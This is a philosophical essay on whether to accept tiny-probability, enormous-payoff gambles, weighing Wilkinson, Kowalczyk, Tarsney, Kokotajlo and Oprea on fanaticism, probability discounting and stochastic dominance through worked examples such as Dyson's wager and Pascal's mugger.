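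Many of the earlier reasons for refusing don't apply here. The donor isn't relying on a stranger's promise, and giving won't attract swindlers. The donor may need to shrink a rough estimate towards a prior, but we can suppose the figure of 1 in 10^100 already allows for this. The remaining question is whether it can be right to let someone die for so small a chance.

### A mugger who cites research

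Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) recasts this kind of long shot as a mugging. The mugger tries to persuade a descendant of Pascal, who also maximises expected utility, by citing research on existential risk instead of claiming magical powers. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* cites Balfour for the worry that expected utility gives implausible weight to tiny probabilities of outcomes such as human extinction.

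The numbers can be enormous. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, quotes Bostrom's estimate that a future civilisation might support 10^52 human lives. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being correct, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth

10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives

Bostrom writes 10^20, but his figures imply a larger number. On the same assumptions, a 1 in 10^40 chance that the contents of a wallet will save humanity is worth ten billion lives.

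Balfour's victim can't reply that a liar can easily make large promises, because the size of the future doesn't depend on the mugger's word. But the mugger can't raise the stakes at will, since he has to use an estimate that other people can check. A better reply than disbelief is that, if the survival of humanity matters this much, almost any competent research group would make better use of the money than the mugger. That is a good reason to refuse him, but someone who maximises expected value would then have to give the money to the research group, which brings us back to Dyson's wager.

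### Can we trust the urge to refuse?

Wilkinson admits his intuition is against funding the research, but he doubts that intuitions about tiny probabilities deserve much weight. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

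These studies show that people are bad at telling small probabilities apart. They give less reason to doubt the intuition about Dyson's wager, since a person can understand exactly how small 1 in 10^100 is and still refuse. The donor who buys nets may not have misjudged the probability, unlike someone who treats a 1% risk as zero.

Monton objects to such long shots because we live only once, so we won't face enough of them for the rare successes to make up for the failures. Wilkinson thinks this is a reasonable concern about a person's own life but a weaker one in ethics, because countless people make moral decisions and their results can average out. Averaging doesn't help Dyson's donor much. If each donation had an independent 1 in 10^100 chance of success, a success would become likely only with about 10^100 donors, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wilkinson suggests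 that the world may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but the chances aren't independent anyway, because every donation fails if the universe has the wrong structure for positronium computing.

### The same choice with bigger numbers

Wilkinson's main case for fanaticism is that rejecting it has even stranger consequences. One of his arguments is the chain of small trade-offs that Beckstead and Thomas also use. He thinks someone could reject that argument without giving up much, so he adds others.

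Suppose a person would rather save 1,000 people for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any finite number. They might still give up saving one person for certain to get a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion. If we multiply the numbers of people saved by 1,000, the choice is between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten trillion. They now prefer the sure thing, although the probabilities and the ratio between the payoffs are the same. These preferences violate what Wilkinson calls Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying every value in two prospects by the same positive number doesn't change which is better.

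They could keep their rankings consistent by refusing to give up any sure benefit, however small, for a one-in-a-million chance of any prize. But the reasoning behind the devil's chain of offers then implies that, for some pair of almost equal probabilities, no prize at the lower probability is better than even the smallest prize at the higher one. For example, a 30% chance of saving every life in the galaxy might be no better than a 30.0000001% chance of curing one headache. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

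The second result is very hard to accept, but Scale Independence is easier to question. Anyone who thinks utility has an upper limit already rejects it. Wilkinson replies that diminishing returns make sense for money but not for moral value, since the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. But as Tarsney also points out, the standard axioms don't settle how much risk to take with lives, so a person could value every life equally and still be more cautious when more lives are at stake.

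Wilkinson also argues from totalism, which ranks outcomes by the total value they contain. On his version, only the relative sizes of differences in value have meaning, and there is no natural unit. The theory therefore can't distinguish a choice between 1 and 2 from a choice between 1,000 and 2,000, so a totalist who treats them differently is relying on facts that aren't part of their own theory of value. But a life looks like a natural unit, and most people can see a difference between one death and a thousand. Wilkinson allows that somebody could build a theory of value with a fixed unit, and objects mainly that it would be less simple, which seems a small drawback for someone who finds fanaticism incredible.

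### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's remaining arguments develop the earlier worry about remote events, such as those in the distant galaxy. What happened in ancient Egypt seems obviously irrelevant to which charity is better today. Philosophers have long used a version of this point against the view that we should maximise average welfare, because on that view whether to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a similar problem.

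Background Independence is the principle that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome never changes the ranking of two prospects. Many utility scales with a ceiling violate it. On one such scale, a world with N million good lives has a utility of N/(N + 1). Suppose one option adds a million good lives for certain and another has a 40% chance of adding a trillion.

| Good lives in ancient Egypt | Expected utility of the sure million | Expected utility of the 40% chance | Better option |
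|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.40 | sure million |
| 10 million | 0.917 | 0.945 | 40% chance |

If the past already contained 10 million good lives, another million makes little difference on this scale, so the person loses little by gambling. Before deciding, they would therefore need to ask an Egyptologist how many good lives the past contained.

Not every ceiling has this effect. The dying person's scale for years of life, applied to lives instead, gives N lives a utility of 1 − e^(−N/1,000). Adding b lives to every outcome multiplies every difference in expected utility by e^(−b/1,000), so the ranking stays the same. But this scale has no lower limit, and it falls ever faster as losses grow. Someone who used it would not be fanatical about good outcomes, but would give up any good to avoid even a tiny risk of a disaster, if the disaster were bad enough.

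Keeping Background Independence doesn't solve the problem, because the donor may not know how much value the past contained. Wilkinson appeals here to stochastic dominance, the weak rule that permitted either answer to Cowen's question about the second Earth. One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it has a higher chance. Almost everyone accepts that a prospect is better than any it dominates.

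A donor can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving an enormous number. For any target for the total value of the world, the certain life makes the difference only if everything else falls short by no more than one life. The long shot can make the difference however far short everything else falls, but only one time in a million. It therefore gives the better chance of reaching the target if a shortfall of no more than one life makes up less than a millionth of the total probability of falling short. This holds for every target if the donor's uncertainty about the past is wide enough and extreme values are likely enough. Wilkinson shows that it holds for a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very thick tails, if its scale is at least a million lives and the prize is large enough. The long shot then stochastically dominates the certain life, so even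 an opponent of fanaticism has to prefer it.

In Wilkinson's last case, the uncertainty concerns the Indus Valley civilisation of the Bronze Age, about which we know less than we do about Egypt. With years of digging, the donor could find out exactly how much value it contained. Whatever the answer, an opponent of fanaticism would then conclude, by Background Independence, that the long shot is no better than saving one life. Yet until they do the research, stochastic dominance requires them to prefer the long shot, even though they know the research would change their mind. Wilkinson regards this as deeply irrational, and as the strongest reason to accept fanaticism.

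But fanatics have the same problem. Lin, who owned a St Petersburg ticket, preferred to trade it before she learned anything about the other ticket, but she would have refused the trade whatever she learned. Kosonen shows in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that stochastic dominance and a principle against this kind of predictable change of mind together imply that fanaticism is false. If we add Background Independence, the three together imply that it is true, so at least one of them must be wrong. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines Wilkinson's argument and a related one by Beckstead and Thomas, and argues that the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism. The Indus Valley case is still awkward for Wilkinson's opponents, but it can't count only against them.

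### Two islands and one boat

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defends a form of fanaticism that applies only to rescues. A volcano threatens two islands, and you captain the only rescue boat. You can certainly reach the small island, where one person lives. Four people live on the large island, but there is only a one-in-three chance that the sea will be calm enough to reach it.

Suppose first that you don't know who is where, and any of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If you go there, each person has a 1-in-5 chance of rescue. If you try for the large island, each has a 4-in-5 chance of being there and then a 1-in-3 chance of rescue, which makes 4 in 15. Everyone has a better chance if you try for the large island, so that seems the better choice. Kowalczyk then argues that it is also better when you do know who is where:

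- Greater chance: in a rescue, an option is better if it gives everyone affected a higher probability of survival.
- Impartiality: saving some number of people is exactly as good as saving the same number of other people.
- Statewise indifference: two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every possible state of the world.
- Transitivity: the same premise that the devil's chain of offers relied on.

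Learning who lives on which island changes who would survive, but not how many would survive in calm or stormy weather. The last three principles therefore imply that the conclusion still holds.

More generally, if n people are on the small island, m are on the large one, and the chance of reaching the large one is p, trying for the large island gives everyone a better chance whenever p × m is greater than n. With one person on the small island, two million on the large one and a one-in-a-million chance of calm water, it roughly doubles everyone's chance, from about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 1 million.

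This argument is stronger than the chain of trade-offs because nobody has to weigh the size of a prize against its probability. Each person only compares two chances of their own survival. Even somebody who usually ignores tiny chances can agree that a larger chance of survival is better than a smaller one. Kowalczyk also shows that the argument is compatible with some very cautious moral views, including one that always gives priority to the worst-off.

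The argument's weakest step is probably the move from not knowing who is where to knowing. Once we know that Ana is alone on the small island, passing her by denies her a certain rescue and gives each of the two million others only a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who thinks we should compare people's claims one at a time may say that Ana's is by far the strongest. They would reject statewise indifference, because they care how the chances are distributed among people as well as how many survive in each kind of weather. This is a serious position in ethics but an uncomfortable one, since going to Ana would then be right only because we happened to find the address book.

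The principles also contradict one another when the population is infinite. Kowalczyk describes an endless row of people and two plans for helping them. Under the first plan, the first person is certain to survive, the second has a 2-in-3 chance, and the next two have a 4-in-9 chance each. Under the second plan, these chances are 0, 1 in 3 and 2 in 9, and everyone further down the row also has a lower chance than under the first. By the greater-chance principle, the first plan is better. But both plans save the same numbers of people with the same probabilities, so by the other principles they are equally good. At least one of the principles must therefore be limited to finite cases.

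Russell suspects that similar restrictions in other arguments for fanaticism may be "telling us that there is something wrong about the underlying ideas". Kowalczyk compares the problem with one Galileo noticed. The square numbers seem fewer than the whole numbers, because many whole numbers aren't squares, yet the two can be paired off one to one. Mathematicians can extend the idea of "equally many" to infinite collections in more than one way without doubting that five is more than three. Similarly, there may be several equally good ways to extend "better" to infinite populations, all of which agree about finite rescues.

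Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't settle Dyson's wager. The people on the islands will die unless somebody saves them, whereas the minds that might run on positronium don't exist and never will if the research fails. We would need a separate argument that creating a good life is as important as saving one. Kowalczyk also concludes only that the long shot is better, and he thinks the argument might be less compelling if it were about what people ought to do.

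He also gives a reason to be uneasy about particular long shots without rejecting fanaticism. Suppose a reliable expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion people. If the expert's margin of error is only 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so we should be quite unsure whether the donation is better than saving one person for certain. But being unsure isn't a reason to refuse, as Pascal found when he allowed for his own mistakes. If the errors are equally likely in either direction, the average is still 1.25 lives, and expected value favours the donation.

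### Treating tiny chances as zero

The simplest way to refuse Dyson's wager is to follow Monton's rule of treating very small probabilities as zero, which Nicolaus Bernoulli had already suggested. Under any threshold above 1 in 10^100, Dyson's donor would give to the net charity.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith gives a practical argument for such a rule. People have limited time and can't calculate probabilities exactly, so any reasonable rule must tolerate small errors. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so we should also be allowed to ignore outcomes with a probability just above zero. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore anything below some threshold, we should tolerate someone who ignores anything below twice that threshold, then three times, and so on until we may ignore everything.

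The devil's thousand-sided die killed a taker who followed this kind of rule, and an offerer can exploit the same weakness with much smaller risks. Suppose a taker ignores every probability below one in a million. The offerer pays them a penny to accept a 5-in-10-million risk of immediate death. The risk is below the threshold, so to the taker this is a free penny. The offerer then makes the same offer again, two million times in all, with an independent risk each time. The taker's chance of surviving the whole series is

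(1 − 0.0000005)^2,000,000 ≈ 0.37

The taker has accepted a 63% risk of death for at most $20,000, a bargain they would certainly have refused as a single offer. The rule that was supposed to keep them out of deathtraps has led them into one. Nearly anyone maximising expected value would have refused the first deal, because a penny is worth a 5-in-10-million risk of death only to somebody who values their own life at less than $20,000.

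The obvious fix is to judge the series as a whole. Two of these deals have a combined risk just below one in a million, and three have a combined risk above it. Someone who adds up the risks would accept two pennies and refuse the third. But they have to keep counting risks they have already survived, so they need to bind themselves, or at least make a habit of asking what would happen if they accepted every offer like this one.

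It is also unclear where a series begins and ends. If it includes only offers from one person, two million people can each offer a single deal. If it includes every small risk in a lifetime, the total risk is far above one in a million, and the taker is no longer allowed to ignore any of them. The same applies to small chances of doing good. Two million independent donations, each with a 5-in-10-million chance of a great success, have a 63% chance of producing at least one. A donor who counts other people's gifts as part of the series can't dismiss their own as too unlikely to matter.

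Judging the series as a whole doesn't prevent the harm when the offers are spread across a group, either. Suppose two million people are each offered a penny, and each acceptance adds a 5-in-10-million risk of killing the same stranger. Each person has only one offer to consider, but if they all accept, the stranger will probably die.

Kosonen's objection that discounting exposes people to money pumps also applies at this threshold. Suppose a donor holds a ticket with a 1.5-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people. They prefer it to saving one person for certain, because its expected value is 1,500 lives and its probability is above the threshold. The offerer then makes both options depend on a coin toss, so that nobody is saved if it lands tails. Before the toss, the ticket's chance is only 0.75 in a million, so the donor ignores it and pays $1 to exchange it for the offer of saving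 one person on heads. If the coin lands heads, the donor wants the ticket again and pays another $1 to get it back. They end up $2 poorer on heads, or $1 poorer on tails, than if they had kept the ticket throughout.

A donor who foresees this can refuse the first exchange or resolve not to make the second. The offerer could then charge a fee to rule out the second exchange in advance. But money pumps don't obviously favour fanaticism. *Expected Value Fanaticism* also lists them among the objections to it, and Lin has already shown how a fanatic can end up paying for nothing.

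### Asking only for stochastic dominance

Tarsney wants a rule that explains, without an arbitrary threshold, why we should take ordinary gambles but may refuse extreme ones. He proposes that an option is permissible if and only if no other available option stochastically dominates it. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second stochastically dominates the first because it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying at least $2, even though it pays nothing if the coin lands heads.

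On its own, the rule seems much too weak. It wouldn't even require a person to choose a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives over a 51% chance of saving 10. Tarsney's main insight is that the rule requires far more of a person who is unsure how much value the rest of the world contains. Wilkinson uses this effect to argue against opponents of fanaticism, while Tarsney bases a theory of choice on it.

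Suppose a gamble saves two lives if a fair coin lands heads and causes one death if it lands tails. The gamble meets a target that doing nothing would miss if the rest of the world falls short by up to two lives and the coin lands heads. It misses a target that doing nothing would meet if the rest of the world exceeds the target by less than one life and the coin lands tails. If we are very uncertain about the value of the rest of the world, that value is about twice as likely to fall in a range two lives wide as in a neighbouring range one life wide. The gamble therefore raises the chance of reaching each target, so the rule requires us to take it.

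Tarsney calculates how closely this matches expected value for someone who is 95% sure that the background value lies within a range of 1,000 lives. Each gamble in the table carries a 50% risk of one death. The last row extends his example to a larger prize.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success at which expected value favours it | Chance at which stochastic dominance requires it |
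|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 25% | above 25.2% |
| 2,000 | above 0.025% | above 0.30% |
| 2 million | above 0.000025% | above 0.30% |

Expected value and stochastic dominance almost agree about the ordinary gamble. For the long shots, expected value accepts an ever smaller chance as the prize grows. Under stochastic dominance, the smallest acceptable chance levels off at about 0.3%, after which a larger prize makes practically no difference. A taker who follows stochastic dominance can therefore refuse a mugger no matter how much he promises.

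The probability below which someone may refuse a long shot depends on how uncertain they are about the background value. When the alternative is saving one life for certain, this cut-off is roughly 1 divided by the width of the range that has a 50% chance of containing the background value. Tarsney thinks this range should be at least a billion lives wide for anyone who cares about the total value of the universe. Such a person would have to accept a long shot with a chance of success well above one in a billion, if the prize is big enough, but could refuse one with a chance of 1 in 10^30.

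An offerer can't exploit this rule by splitting up a risk, as they can with Bernoulli's fixed threshold. The penny deals carry tiny risks, but with enough background uncertainty the rule would require a taker who counts their own life among the lives at stake to refuse each one, as expected value does. Its weakness is instead that it permits so much. Suppose a donor can save one life for certain, swaps this for a 1 in 10^30 chance of saving 10^52 lives, and then swaps that for saving one life for certain and losing a dollar. The rule permits each swap because neither option dominates the other, but the donor ends up plainly worse off than at the start. To avoid this, they again need to consider the series as a whole.

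The cut-off also depends heavily on cosmology. Tarsney notes that in many models of the early universe, if the whole cosmos shrank to the size of the Earth, the part we can observe would be much smaller than a grain of sand. The Earth's volume is about 10^30 times that of a coarse grain of sand. If value grows with volume, taking these models seriously could widen the background range by a factor of 10^30 and lower the cut-off from one in a billion to about 1 in 10^39. A donor who could refuse the 1 in 10^30 chance would then have to accept it because of galaxies that nobody will ever observe. Wilkinson objects to a similar dependence on ancient Egypt.

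Tarsney accepts that his rule may demand some gambles that look fanatical. If it does, he thinks we should accept those gambles rather than give up the rule, because choosing a dominated option is so hard to justify. He has a point, since the dominated option is no more likely than the alternative to reach any target the donor has in mind. But the rule only permits the donor to refuse extreme long shots. It also permits them to let someone die of malaria for a 1 in 10^100 chance of success, so it can't explain why that would be a mistake.

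### The other heavy tail

In the arguments so far, the only harm from failure is the loss of the life that the nets would have saved. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) question this in *Counterproductive Altruism*. Effective altruists often argue that the best charities do hundreds or thousands of times as much good as ordinary ones. On this view, the distribution of results has a heavy right tail, meaning that extremely good results are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the usual evidence for this also supports a heavy left tail, in which a few well-meant projects do enormous harm.

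One of their arguments is about crowding out. If a goal is important enough, somebody else may achieve it without you. Taking on the project might discourage a more competent team from starting, and your failure would then do as much harm as your success would have done good. *Counterproductive Altruism* adds that a class of projects can do more harm than good on average even if nearly all of them are beneficial, because a few disasters can outweigh the rest.

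Suppose a project has a 3-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people who would otherwise die, and a 2-in-a-million chance of crowding out a team that would have saved them. Its expected value is 3,000 − 2,000 = 1,000 lives. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would be −1,000. Hardly anyone could tell these cases apart in practice, so a donor can be right about how many lives are at stake and still have no idea whether the project is worth funding.

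A possible disaster matters even more under Tarsney's rule. If the project might cost a billion lives, it is more likely than the nets to lead to a very bad total, so it doesn't stochastically dominate them unless the donor's uncertainty about the rest of the world is much wider than a billion lives. For a project that might either secure or destroy a future of 10^52 lives, the uncertainty would have to be wider than 10^52. The cut-off of one in a billion therefore applies only to long shots with no comparable chance of doing harm.

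None of this refutes fanaticism. If a donor had good evidence that success was more likely than harm, a large enough prize would still outweigh saving one life for certain. Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that looking for possible harms deserves more effort, and that stopping a disastrous project can be among the best things anyone does. A fanatic could accept this and spend the $2,000 finding out which long shots are dangerous. But research into positronium might also crowd out better research, or lead to endless lives of misery instead of bliss. To know whether to fund it, Dyson's donor would have to compare the probabilities of success and harm, both around 1 in 10^100, and nobody knows how to tell which is larger.
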